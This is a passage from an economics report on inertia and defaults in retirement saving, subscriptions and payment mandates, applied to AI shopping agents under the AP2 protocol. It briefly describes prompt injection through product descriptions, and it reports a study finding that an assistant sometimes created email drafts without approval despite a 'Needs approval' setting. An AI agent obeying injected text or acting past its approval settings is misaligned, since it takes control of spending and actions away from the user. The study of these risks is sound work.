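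Requiring an answer is most useful when people have a view. In a survey that Carroll and colleagues cite, workers' ideal saving rate averaged 14% of pay, close to what many financial experts would recommend. People are often much less sure about investments, so the researchers suggest requiring them to choose a contribution rate while keeping a default fund.

### Giving similar people different defaults

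Researchers can also learn from people's inaction by changing the default. At the health company that Madrian and Shea studied, 37% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, and 86% were in it when they were enrolled unless they opted out. If the two groups were alike, about 37% wanted to join enough to sign up, 14% wanted to stay out enough to opt out, and the other 49% kept whichever default the company set.

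Of the 86% who were in the plan under automatic enrollment, fewer than half had a strong enough preference to join on their own. We can't tell from comparing the two defaults what the 49% would have said if the company had asked. Carroll and colleagues argue that many would have said yes, because 69% joined when the financial company required an answer. They take this as evidence that automatic enrollment does not work mainly by tricking people into saving. That seems right, but the two companies had different staff and matches, so we can't use the 69% to work out how the 49% would have split.

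With contribution rates, people can react to a new default in more ways. Goldin and Reck (2017), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, sort people by what they would do under each of two defaults. Someone who wants to save 10% may change the rate whether the default is 3% or 6%. Someone else may keep a 3% default but change a 6% one, or the reverse. A fourth person would keep either. Since 3% and 6% can't both be her ideal rate, keeping the 3% default shows only that the rate wasn't bad enough to make her change it.

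Researchers usually see each employee under only one default. They can estimate how many employees contribute 3% by preference and how many do so only because it is the default, but they can't tell which group a particular employee belongs to.

### Making it easier to leave

If people act as soon as acting becomes easier, their earlier silence was probably not approval. Carroll and colleagues describe a program called Quick Enrollment, which some companies offered to employees who had not joined their 401(k). In one version, the employee received a postcard with a contribution rate and an investment mix already filled in. She could join by signing and mailing the postage-paid card. In another, she joined through a website where she chose her own contribution rate but could accept a ready-made investment mix.

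Quick Enrollment raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points compared with ordinary opt-in enrollment. All of the additional participants could have joined earlier through the usual phone or internet system but had not.

The postcard saved effort, but it also reduced a complicated decision to a yes or no, and some people may have taken the printed contribution rate as advice. A few may have joined because the card persuaded them rather than because they already wanted to. This objection applies less to the website because employees had to pick their own rate there.

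### The "as-if" cost of leaving

An employee may have been glad to avoid a form even if she would have joined the plan had her company made her fill it in. To judge whether her silence harmed her, an economist has to know how much of the switching cost is real. Goldin and Reck (2020), in a later version of their paper, call the switching cost an "as-if" cost because people behave as if leaving the default would cost them that much.

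As with any switching cost, a saver leaves only if her gain from the option she likes best exceeds the as-if cost, *γ*. If *u*(*x*\*) is the value of that option to her, her actual welfare after leaving is

*u*(*x*\*) − *πγ*

where *π*, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the as-if cost that she really bears.

Suppose two employees would each gain $1,200 by moving from 3% to 6%, and each has an as-if cost of $2,000. Both stay at 3%, and their payroll records are identical. For the first, the whole $2,000 is real, perhaps because she finds financial decisions exhausting, so staying leaves her $800 better off. For the second, only $100 of the cost is real effort, so *π* is 5% and staying leaves her $1,100 worse off.

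In the 2017 version, Goldin and Reck worked out what several explanations for staying at a default imply about *π*.

| Why the saver stays | Share of the as-if cost that is real |
|---|---|
| Leaving takes effort, and she judges it correctly | All of it |
| She has present bias and knows it | The weight she gives the future, such as 70% |
| She has present bias and always expects to act soon | Close to none, since she may put off even a small task forever |
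| She never notices that she has a choice | None |
| She favors whatever is already in place | None, if this is purely a bias |
| She takes the default as advice, though it was not meant for her | None |

For example, leaving aside ordinary discounting, a saver who knows that she gives the future a weight of 0.7 will treat a $250 task as if it cost about $357. Several of these explanations may apply to the same person, and different employees may stay for different reasons. Goldin and Reck say it is hard to imagine a convincing test to measure the real share. Experiments like the one in Afghanistan can narrow down the causes, but someone still has to judge how much a person loses when, say, a decision takes up her attention.

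### Choosing a default without knowing the cause

This uncertainty affects what employers should do. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) compared models in which people stay at the default because of the effort of changing it, procrastination, inattention or anchoring. The best default, and how much it helped, depended on the model. They found reasonably strong cases for setting the default at the highest rate the employer matches and, "contrary to common wisdom," at zero.

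A worse default could leave people better off by prompting them to change it. The present-biased saver described earlier would have to spend $250 worth of effort to change her rate, and she puts it off as long as she loses less than about $107 a month by waiting. If she loses $100 a month, she may still be waiting after three years and have lost $3,600. If she lost $120 a month, she would change her rate at once and lose only the $250.

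Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where the effort of changing varies over time and people know their own habits. People close to their ideal rate lose little by waiting, and people far from it act quickly, but those in between can lose a lot. An unchanged setting is therefore most misleading when it is moderately bad. In the model, requiring everyone to choose works best when people procrastinate a great deal. When they procrastinate less, a default in the middle suits employees with similar needs, while a default toward one end, such as zero, may suit employees whose needs vary more.

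Goldin and Reck used one company's 401(k) records to estimate when it should have set a default and when it should have made everyone choose. If less than 8% of the as-if cost of opting out was real (about $160 for the median employee), the company should have made everyone choose. Otherwise, it should have set the default that the fewest people would leave, which was the contribution rate that earned the full match. They assume that people choose well when they do choose. If people would still save too little, a high default looks better.

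If most of the as-if cost is real, requiring everyone to choose is the worst policy in their model, because it imposes that cost on everyone. In their 2017 version, they conclude that uncertainty about the cost favors the default that the fewest people leave. The 8% threshold may not hold elsewhere, since it implies a total as-if cost of about $2,000, far above Choukhmane's $250.

*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) makes a more general case for minimizing opt-outs. It shows that as opting out takes less effort, the default that fewest people leave converges with the one that makes people best off. The paper's simulations suggest that the two remain close when opting out takes more effort. An employer who thinks people stay too readily could also charge a fee to those who keep the default and share the money equally among all employees. This works only if people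 already know what they want, because otherwise they might make a token change without thinking, just to avoid the fee.

The rule also treats the difficulty of opting out as fixed. An employer following it takes a low opt-out count as a sign that the contribution rate suits many people. But an employer could get the same count by hiding the opt-out form, without making the rate any more suitable. An AI provider could likewise keep users from changing a spending permission by making it hard to find, without making the permission suit them any better.

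### When leaving a setting alone is sensible

People delegate partly to avoid checking the work themselves. If an AI agent makes 200 purchases a year and checking each one takes a minute that the user values at 50 cents, checking them all costs her $100. If catching a mistake saves her $10, checking is worthwhile only if more than 10 purchases, or 5%, are mistakes. With an error rate of 1%, she would spend $100 worth of time to save $20.

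She doesn't know the error rate at the start, but she can estimate it without checking every purchase. If she checks 60 purchases at random, at a cost of $30, and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. She can then reasonably stop checking, as long as neither the agent nor the kind of purchase changes. She will have overridden nothing, just like a user who never checked.

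Delay can be sensible too. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person may be waiting for a day when the task will be easier. An employee with a new baby might do well to leave her pension decision until a quieter month, and a rule that made her choose now would prevent that. Carroll and colleagues add that some people would welcome having a well-meaning third party decide for them.

A right to leave can also be valuable to someone who never uses it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a fund manager does something that would cost a saver $5,000 unless she left in time. The right to leave is then worth up to $100 a year to her, even though she would expect to need it only once in 50 years. A manager who fears losing attentive savers may also treat everyone in the fund better.

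But the right is worth $100 a year only if she would use it when it mattered. A month after the auditor reported the company behind Sweden's Allra funds, about a third of the funds' savers had left. If her chance of leaving in time were also one in three, the right would be worth about $33 a year.

### Having control and using it

A user may be able to stop her agent without knowing when she should, and she may know that she should without doing it. The chance that she stops a bad purchase is

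(chance that cancelling works in time) × (chance that she notices the purchase) × (chance that she acts once she has noticed)

If a user can cancel any purchase her agent makes, but notices one bad purchase in ten and cancels half of those, she stops 5% of the bad purchases. The other 95% go through, even though she had the power to cancel them.

Retirement savers usually have the power but may not know when to use it, like the Swedes whose default fund began to borrow.

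Other savers seem to know and still do nothing. Carroll and colleagues studied a survey sent to 1,503 employees of one company who had not joined its 401(k). The survey asked how much they were saving, how much they should ideally be saving, and when, if ever, they planned to join. Of the 123 who replied, 3.3% joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of the 1,380 who did not reply.

The comparison is weak because the 3.3% represents only four people and employees chose whether to reply. Still, if forgetting about the plan had been the main obstacle, more of those who had just answered questions about it would probably have joined. Some may have thought about the plan and decided against it, so the result does not show that all of them wanted to join.

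An AI provider could examine each part of control separately. It could test how quickly a cancellation stops a payment, ask a random sample of users whether they recognize last week's purchases, and find out how many of those who disliked a purchase tried to reverse it.

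## Subscriptions and automatic payments

When someone subscribes to a streaming service, she allows the company to charge her card every month until she cancels. This permission is closer to a standing instruction to an AI agent than a 401(k) contribution is, because the money goes to a seller, who keeps it even if she has forgotten about the service.

### When a new card forces a decision

Payment records alone can't separate contented subscribers from forgetful ones, but a replacement card can help. It has a new expiration date and security code, so a subscription that used to continue if the subscriber did nothing will now usually end unless she gives the seller her new details.

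In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used this change to study ten large US subscription services in areas such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, using records from a payment card network. All the subscribers received a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up.

About 2% of the original subscribers left in most months, but about 8% left in each of the two months around a card replacement, or roughly 12 extra departures for every 100 original subscribers. The increase was similar whether the new card came after 6, 12 or 18 months, so people were not simply tiring of the services at a certain point.

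Most people kept using the new cards, although some subscribers might have moved their payments to a different card. The number of purchases on the new cards soon returned almost to normal, and purchases of gas and groceries recovered fully.

At one service, subscribers rarely left in ordinary months, but more than 30% left around the time their payment card was replaced. A manager who looked only at the ordinary months would have thought these customers were unusually satisfied.

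A person who leaves when her card changes may still have wanted the service a little, but not enough to type in a new number. About 20% of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more, for any reason, later came back. Some people who leave at a forced renewal therefore probably do so by accident or mildly regret it, just as some people who stay subscribed do.

Einav and colleagues built two models to explain the pattern. In the first, a subscriber cancels once the service is worth less to her than its price, but only in months when she thinks about the subscription. On average, she has an 18% chance of thinking about it in a given month, which works out to about once every five and a half months. The chance ranges from 4.5% at one service, or once every 22 months, to 50% at another.

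In the second model, subscribers are always attentive but face a switching cost when they cancel in an ordinary month or renew after a card replacement. Both models fit the records well, so the records alone cannot show whether inattention or switching costs matter more. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably does, mainly because of other research that compared the two.

### What inertia is worth to sellers

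Sellers earn 87% more on average in the inattention model than they would if subscribers reconsidered every month, and 120% more in the switching-cost model. The increase varies widely between services. For one service, the inattention model predicts that subscriptions last 14.2 months on average, but would last 3.9 months if people paid attention. At $10 a month, the seller would collect $142 from each subscriber instead of $39. For another service, the model predicts 23.8 months instead of 20.4, so the seller gains little from inattention.

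The gain was also larger from people who had taken a cash advance on a credit card, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a sign of limited financial knowledge. They made up only 1.4% of the sample, but they were less attentive and more profitable to keep.

The provider of an AI agent could have a similar incentive. If the provider took a commission on every purchase, it would earn more by not reminding users of mandates they had forgotten.

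These estimates treat the set of original subscribers as fixed. Sellers would gain less from inertia if people who expected to forget about a subscription did not start one.

### Readers who refused to sign up

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested whether people refuse trials that renew automatically. In 2018, they randomly assigned trial offers to about 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. Some trials renewed automatically into a paid subscription, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99.

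After the trial, subscribers paid an introductory price for two months and then €34.99 a month. To cancel, they had to call, write a letter or email, or use the newspaper's contact page.

The table compares readers who saw an automatically renewing offer with those whose trial would have ended by itself.

| Outcome | Effect of automatic renewal |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
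| Share of days subscribed, first months after the trial | 20% to 38% higher |
| Readers who subscribed at any time in the 20 months after the trial | 7% fewer |
| Readers who subscribed at any time, including the trial | 23% fewer |

Automatic renewal deterred some readers from subscribing at first, but more of those who signed up stayed. After about a year, the newspaper still had fewer subscribers among readers who had seen the renewing offers. The 23% figure includes people who would have taken only the trial, so the 7% figure is a better guide to the lasting loss. All of these effects concern a small minority, since only about 0.3% of readers subscribed during the trial period.

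Many who stayed on did not seem to want the newspaper. More than half of those still subscribed after an automatically renewing trial did not visit the website in the following two weeks. Two weeks is a short time, but Miller and colleagues also found that nearly all the extra subscribers eventually cancelled, so they are unlikely to have come to value the subscription.

The researchers estimate that about 46% of readers are inert, meaning that they often fail to cancel when they want to. An inert reader has an 85% chance of failing each month. Suppose she takes a free trial, doesn't want the newspaper afterward, and gets one chance a month to cancel, starting just before the trial ends. She has a 61% chance (0.85³) of still paying in the third month, when the full price begins. On average, she will pay the full price for about four months, a total of roughly €143, on top of the introductory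 price.

A reader who knows she may not cancel on time has good reason to turn down a free trial. Miller and colleagues estimate that between 83% and 92% of inert readers know this about themselves. They infer this mainly from the 35% drop in sign-ups, because readers who expected to cancel on time should have found both kinds of trial about equally attractive.

Some readers may instead have disliked the offer of automatic renewal, or taken it as a sign that the newspaper could not be trusted. The researchers' model allows for this reaction, and they found signs that it kept some keen readers from ever subscribing. The researchers also assume that an inert reader either knows exactly how often she will fail to act or thinks she will always act. Real people are probably somewhere in between, so the share who foresee their inertia is much less certain than the fall in sign-ups.

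The newspaper earned about €25 more per 1,000 readers who saw offers with automatic renewal, though by the sixteenth month the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The estimates can also be applied to the earlier example, in which half of a group of AI agent users are content with their grocery mandates. If 46% of the discontented users are inert and the rest act at once, about 39% of the discontented will keep the mandate through the first month. A user who has stayed silent for that month is about 71% likely to be content, up from 50%. All the remaining discontented users are inert, so a second month of silence raises the chance only to 74%.

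People who accept a standing permission may also differ from those who refuse it. The share of readers who wrongly expected to cancel on time was up to five times as high among those who took an automatically renewing trial as among readers in general. A provider that studied only users with an active standing permission would miss those who declined one because they expected to forget about it.

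### Hiding the minimum payment

People can also leave a standing instruction in place and adjust their behavior around it. British credit card holders can arrange to pay the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance automatically each month. Paying only the minimum clears a debt slowly because the minimum falls as the debt falls. At 18.9% interest and with no new spending, a £1,000 debt takes 18 years and 6 months to clear with minimum payments, but 5 years and 1 month with fixed monthly payments of £25.

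*The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, run with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, on whether hiding the option to pay only the minimum automatically would reduce credit card debt. The experiment covered 40,708 new cards. When setting up automatic payments, about half of the cardholders saw options to pay the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance. The others saw only the fixed and full options, but could still arrange minimum payments by phone.

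At first, the change seemed to work very well. The share of cardholders with automatic minimum payments fell from 36.9% to 9.6%, and most of the difference went to fixed payments. Six months later, the share who paid exactly the minimum was 7 percentage points below the comparison group's 30%. The researchers calculate that debt would have fallen by about 4.5% if nothing else had changed.

But debt did not measurably fall. Cardholders who had not seen the minimum option owed an average of £4 more, with a margin of error from £30 less to £38 more. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues found three reasons:

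- Many people chose a fixed payment close to the minimum. As their balances grew, the minimum often caught up with it.
- Fewer people set up any automatic payment, and slightly more missed a payment.
- People whose automatic payments were higher made smaller payments by hand.

Many cardholders probably could not afford to pay more. Of the 3,753 whose bank accounts the researchers could see, half had effectively run out of cash at some point in the 90 days before opening the card. *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) reports a later experiment in which hiding the minimum amount in a payment app also failed to raise payments.

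The automatic payments hardly changed. Among people in the treated group who had a fixed payment on their second statement, 88% still had one on their seventh, nearly all for the same amount. But some were changing the size of their manual payments, so the automatic setting alone would make them seem more passive than they were. Similarly, someone whose AI agent orders groceries might respond by buying less herself. She would then control her total spending without revoking the agent's mandate or overriding any of its orders.

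### India's recurring-payment mandates

India has detailed rules for standing permissions to take money. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) brings together central bank instructions that date back to 2019. It covers recurring payments made by card, from a prepaid account or through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system.

A customer must pass an extra security check to set up a mandate. Every mandate must state how long it is valid, and she can change that period or withdraw the mandate at any time. If the amount varies, she can set a maximum for each payment. At least 24 hours before a payment, the bank or other issuer must tell her the merchant's name, the amount and the time. She can then refuse that payment or withdraw the mandate.

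To do either, she must pass another security check. The check protects her from someone else cancelling her insurance, but it also makes stopping a payment harder than allowing it, which requires no action.

After the first payment, payments of up to ₹15,000 need no further security check. The limit is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. Both limits apply to each payment, and the rules set no monthly total. A merchant with a mandate for weekly payments of ₹15,000 could take ₹60,000 in four weeks without the customer confirming any of the payments. The customer's other spending limits do not apply to payments under the mandate.

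Cancelling an automatic payment can be harder than the rules suggest. In *RBI asks NPCI to review UPI Autopay amid concerns over unexplained debits*, Verma and Kayastha (2026) report that complaints about involuntary mandates and difficulty cancelling began to mount in late 2025. Citing three people aware of the matter, they say the central bank asked the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, to look into erroneous payments.

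Customers may also have trouble finding their mandates, because they often use several payment apps. Angel One's *NPCI Plans Unified E-Mandate Tracking Feature Across All UPI Payment Apps* describes a plan to show all of a customer's mandates in one place. To cancel one, a customer would still have to use the app where she created it.

HDFC Bank's *cancel upi autopay mandate* advises customers to cancel at least two or three days before the next payment. A customer who remembers a subscription only when the 24-hour notice arrives is too late to follow this advice, although the central bank's rules require that she still be able to refuse the payment.

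#### What the official figures count

NPCI's figures do not show how often customers use these rights to revoke a mandate or refuse a single payment. The series listed by Dataful, an Indian data site, cover new mandates and attempted payments, with separate counts of approved and declined payments.

Declined payments are a poor substitute for data on revoked mandates. According to The Mainstream's *UPI Autopay wins merchant trust on scale and cost* (2026), the approval rate fell from about 50% in January 2024 to 30% in November 2025, while monthly transactions grew from about 119 million to 1,272 million. A customer who has not revoked her mandate may have a payment declined because her account is empty. She may still want the service, or she may have left the account empty on purpose because that is easier than cancelling.

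Iyer's *UPI Autopay Friction Persists Despite Million-User Exit Rate* reports 30,000 cancellations a day through an NPCI portal and equates them with 1% of monthly mandate volume. That would be about 900,000 cancellations a month out of 90 million, but it is unclear what the 90 million refers to, since NPCI recorded far more transactions than that in November 2025. The count also excludes cancellations made elsewhere, so it cannot be used as an exit rate.

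### Expiry, forced renewal and advance notice

When subscribers have to renew actively, more of them leave because doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it. Besides the American card replacements, Einav and colleagues cite a Danish government study in which subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel after a seller's attempt to charge them failed.

Requiring subscribers to actively renew every six months would reduce, but not eliminate, what sellers earn from inertia. Suppose a seller would collect $100 from fully attentive subscribers and now collects $187, the average in the inattention model. Einav and colleagues estimate that the six-month requirement would cut the extra $87 by 45%, leaving the seller with about $148. Requiring monthly renewal would eliminate all of the extra revenue, but subscribers would have to spend time renewing services they wanted to keep.

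India's new rules let issuers transfer existing mandates to a replacement card, so a customer who gets a new card may not have to choose which payments to continue. This helps a customer whose insurance might otherwise lapse, but it also keeps a forgotten subscription going. A mandate's expiry could also prompt that choice, but the rules set no maximum validity period, so a mandate could last for decades.

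The newspaper trials show that the effect of expiry can be hard to measure. Readers who took an automatically renewing trial were about 13 times as likely to pay for at least a month as those whose trial expired. But expiry was part of the offer, and the expiring trials attracted people who never meant to stay. After allowing for this, Miller and colleagues estimate that at least 23% of those who took a renewing trial were still subscribed a month later only because it had renewed automatically. An AI provider that compared temporary mandates with permanent ones would face the same problem if users could choose between them.

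Advance notice prompts people to think about a payment but still lets it go through if they do nothing. The payday messages in the Afghan savings experiment had little effect after the first one. India's notices may work better, because they arrive before the money leaves the account and customers can refuse the payment. To find out, a bank could randomly give some customers one day's notice and others five, then count how many refused a payment or ended the mandate.

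## How an agent's spending mandate differs from a payroll default

A payroll default sends a fixed share of pay to one account, and a streaming subscription lets one company charge for one service. Under an agent mandate, software chooses what to buy, from which shop and at what price. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, details how such a mandate can work. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reported that Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards.

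### How a mandate becomes a purchase

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, allows for two situations. If the user is present, she sees and approves each finished order, which amounts to per-action approval. If she is away, the agent buys within limits that she approved earlier. Those limits sit in "open" mandates, which the agent turns into "closed" mandates when it has found a particular purchase:

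1. The user describes what she wants. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which can list the items and shops she allows, and an open payment mandate, which can limit the amount and the cards it may use.
2. A "trusted surface," a screen run by conventional software instead of AI, shows her the drafts. Once she approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, this software signs them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final order, including the price.
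4. The agent writes a closed version of each mandate for that one order and signs both with its own digital key. The open mandates name this key, so another agent can't use them.
5. The company that provides her payment details checks the closed payment mandate against her limits and releases a credential for the order. The shop checks the closed checkout mandate, and the payment goes through.

The signature in the second step may come from the user's key or the agent provider's key. If the provider signs, shops and payment companies have to trust that it obtained the user's consent.

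In a sample purchase in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user allows an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200 within an hour. The agent finds them for $199, and the closed payment mandate is timestamped 13 seconds after the open one. Payment is immediate unless the mandate gives a later date, so a user who wanted to undo the purchase would probably have to return the shoes.

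In version 0.1, AP2 called the advance permission an "intent mandate" and the approval of a finished order a "cart mandate." The intent mandate could include the agent's understanding of the request, written in ordinary language. The newer open mandates consist mainly of limits that a computer can check, such as product codes, shops and amounts. If a user asks for comfortable shoes, the shop can check that the agent bought one of the listed products, but not that the shoes are comfortable.

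AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text from an outsider, such as a product description, gives the agent new instructions. They therefore treat every AI agent as a potential attacker and rely on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. A $200 mandate blocks a $5,000 order, but a bad purchase for $199 would pass the same checks as a good one.

### Expiry and revocation

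AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to finish its task, but the expiry date is optional. The specification includes no procedure for revoking a mandate early.

The fuller documentation recommends that the agent's app let users manage their active mandates, and describes time limits and notifications as important for keeping users in control. An app could therefore offer a "revoke" button that deletes the mandate. But the checks that AP2 lists for shops and payment companies do not include whether the user has withdrawn her permission. If the button failed, purchases within the limits could still pass those checks until the mandate expired, unless she blocked her card. India's rules for recurring payments, by contrast, give the customer a right to withdraw a mandate at any time.

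A one-hour permission to buy sneakers also expires before inertia can have an effect. The comparison with retirement saving applies only to permissions that last for months. These may become common. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that payments are becoming "continuous, policy-driven processes" instead of events that a user triggers.

AP2 can express part of the grocery mandate described at the beginning. The payment mandate can name the two shops, cap each order at $150 and allow one order a week for 52 weeks. It can also set a total budget. With a budget of $6,000, the agent would have to stop after 40 orders of $150. Without one, it could spend up to $7,800 over the year.

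The list of permitted items is harder to carry over, because AP2 does not yet support using one list for several orders. A provider could design its own limit, or it could omit the list and let the agent buy anything the two shops sell. Omitting the list would be simpler but would give the agent much more freedom.

### Whether users can take a permission back

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems, mostly from academic research, for giving individual users their own agent permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Two of those six allowed changes only between sessions, so a user could not withdraw a permission during a long task. Two other systems adjusted their rules based on what the user allowed or refused, but did not let the user undo the adjustments.

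Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They gave the agents access to email or files, not money, and then tried to take the access away. Most of the agents did better than the academic proposals at letting users change their minds. The main exception was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, where they found no way in the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions began without the permission, but an old session still had it when the user returned to it. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove the permission permanently were to change the computer's own settings, where available, or to uninstall the app.

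A setting may also allow more than its name suggests. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for email drafts, but Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A researcher who looked only at the settings would have concluded that they approved every action. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

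These products change quickly, and revoking a payment mandate may work differently from revoking access to a folder. Anyone who wants to interpret a low revocation rate should first grant a mandate, revoke it and see whether the agent can still buy something.

### The two arrangements compared

| | Payroll default | Agent mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | The employer, and they apply if the employee does nothing | The user, or the agent with her approval |
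| Decisions that follow | The same share of every paycheck | An item, price and shop for every purchase |
| Whether errors are visible | The payslip shows the deduction, but perhaps not the missed match | A wrong item is obvious on delivery, but a poor price may not be |
| Whether errors are reversible | She can get a refund within 90 days, and later she still owns the money | She depends on cancellations, returns and refunds |
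| Who gains from inattention | The employer, if a low rate reduces its match | Shops, and the provider if it earns commission |
| Legal duties | US law requires prudence and loyalty in choosing the default fund | AP2 adds no duty to find the user a good deal |
| Whether conduct can change | The rate stays fixed unless the plan has auto-escalation, but a fund can change its investments | The agent can start choosing differently under the same limits |

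A user has to approve an AP2 mandate before it takes effect, so the mandate is better evidence of her wishes than a default contribution rate, at least at first. But the agent drafts the mandate, so she is like an employee who signs a Quick Enrollment card with the rate already printed on it. She may accept a $200 limit that she wouldn't have chosen herself.

Her approval also becomes less informative as the agent makes more decisions. An employee paid every two weeks has 26 deductions a year, and if she accepts the first, she will probably accept the next at the same rate. A grocery agent may place 52 different orders in a year. If each order has a 2% chance of containing something the user would reject, she has about a 65% chance of receiving at least one such order (1 − 0.98<sup>52</sup>).

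A user may not see the record of the orders her agent places. Under AP2, the shop and the payment processor send their receipts to the agent, so unless the app passes them on, she may have only a total on her card statement. An employee's payslip is also incomplete, but each deduction follows the same simple rule, so the employee can check a year of them in a minute.

The legal difference is largest when the agent makes a poor purchase within its limits. In private-sector US retirement plans, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act requires the people who choose the default fund to act prudently and solely in savers' interests. AP2 deals with proof of permission, not the quality of the agent's judgment. Suppose a mandate allows any bag of coffee up to $20, and the agent pays $19 for one the user could have bought for $12. The signed mandate would help show that she authorized the purchase,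 though her contract with the provider or consumer law might still protect her.

The user would have a stronger case if the agent broke the mandate's limits. Version 0.1 of AP2 suggests comparing the mandate with the order when an agent exceeds its budget or buys the wrong item, but each payment network would still decide who bears the loss.

An employer may save on matching contributions when employees stay at a low rate, but it sets that rate in advance, usually for everyone it enrolls. A shop can decide separately for each order an agent places. In one AP2 example, a concert seller has three kinds of seat that fit the user's request. The seller can either ask her to choose or can sell her the cheapest suitable tickets. It weighs the chance of losing the sale if it asks against the chance of a return if it doesn't. Sellers have less reason to ask a user who never returns anything.

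The agent's behavior can also change without new approval from the user. The mandate identifies the agent by its key, and AP2 does not require a provider that installs a new model to change the key or ask the user again. The version number in an AP2 mandate, which shops and payment companies must match exactly, refers to the document's format, not the model.

### The effort of keeping each setting

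Keeping a payroll default takes no effort, but under per-action approval the user has to respond every time the agent asks. She can avoid this by granting a broad mandate, which then continues without further effort.

If an agent makes 60 purchases a year and each approval takes 20 seconds, approving them all takes 20 minutes a year. A mandate might take one minute to set up. A user could reasonably prefer the mandate even if she would like somewhat more control, especially if the agent rarely makes mistakes. But the mandate would stay in force after the agent began to make more mistakes.

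Small differences in how often people switch can produce a large shift over time. Let *m* be the share of users with a broad mandate. If a share *a* of the other users grant one each month, and a share *r* of those with a mandate go back to per-action approval, then

*m*<sub>next month</sub> = *m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*a*

Suppose *a* is 10% and *r* is 1%. If everyone starts with per-action approval, 68% will have a broad mandate after a year, and the share will eventually approach *a*/(*a* + *r*), or 91%. If everyone starts with a broad mandate, 93% will have one after a year. The first group moves a long way toward broad mandates even if nobody in it comes to trust the agent more. The starting setting still makes a difference of 25 percentage points after a year, so a provider can also influence the result by choosing that setting.

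Inertia can also keep people approving each action instead of setting up a mandate. Suppose setting up a mandate would take a user two minutes, prompts take her 30 seconds a week, and she gives time spent after today a weight of 0.7. If she waits a week, she will spend 2.5 minutes in total, but that feels like 1.75, which is less than the two minutes she would spend today. She therefore waits, and may do the same every week, although she spends 26 minutes a year on prompts. If the prompt had an "always allow" button that took no longer to press than "allow once," she would have nothing to put off. The pull toward broad mandates should therefore be strongest where users can grant one without leaving the prompt.

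Spending limits may also drift upward. If an order comes to $162 and the limit is $150, the agent has to stop until the user approves the order herself or signs a new mandate. She may set the new limit at $200 to avoid another interruption. A limit that is $50 too high causes no interruptions, so nothing prompts her to lower it.

Users who must approve each purchase may not examine every one. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people who received too many privacy requests became more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access. A user who taps "allow" 60 times without reading does more work than one who grants a broad mandate, but has nearly the same control.

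With an expiry date, keeping a broad mandate also takes some effort, but after a few routine renewals the user may approve the next one as automatically as any other prompt.

### Counting mandates, purchases or people

Users can look passive or active in the same records, depending on what the provider counts. Suppose 1,000 users each have one mandate, and their agents make 60,000 purchases in a year. The users revoke 50 mandates and override 600 purchases.

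| What the provider counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revocations per mandate | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Overrides per purchase | 600 / 60,000 | 1% |
| Users who overrode a purchase, if 60 users made 10 overrides each | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |
| Users who overrode a purchase, if 600 users made one override each | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |

A provider could report the same 1% override rate whether the overrides came from 60 of its 1,000 users or from 600. If they came from 60, the other 940 went a year without changing any purchase. If they came from 600, most users caught something and acted on it, although each may have missed other mistakes.

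If each purchase independently had a 1% chance of being overridden, about 45% of users would override at least one of their 60 purchases (1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>). If only 6% did, overrides would be heavily concentrated among a few users, who might be unusually attentive or have agents that make more mistakes.

Purchases also differ in size. If users override 1% of purchases, and the average purchase is $40 but the average overridden purchase is $200, then those overrides account for 5% of spending. Users may be checking expensive orders and ignoring cheap ones, which would be a sensible use of their time.

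The number of mandates depends on how the provider issues them. If it issued a new one-hour mandate for each purchase, the same activity would produce 60,000 mandates. With 50 revocations, the revocation rate would fall from 5% to less than 0.1% without any change in users' behavior. Monthly exit rates would also mean little for mandates that last an hour.

Comparisons with retirement saving should also use matching units. If 50 of 1,000 employees change their contribution rate in a year, 5% of employees have acted. Dividing those 50 changes by the year's 26,000 paycheck deductions would instead give a rate of 0.2%. The 5% of mandates that users revoked should be compared with the 5% of employees who acted.

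### What inertia predicts

A provider could randomly start some new users with per-action approval and others with a broad mandate, and let all of them switch. If people know what they want and find switching easy, the two groups should have similar settings within weeks. If inertia matters, the difference should last for months, and users should switch from per-action approval to a mandate faster than they switch the other way.

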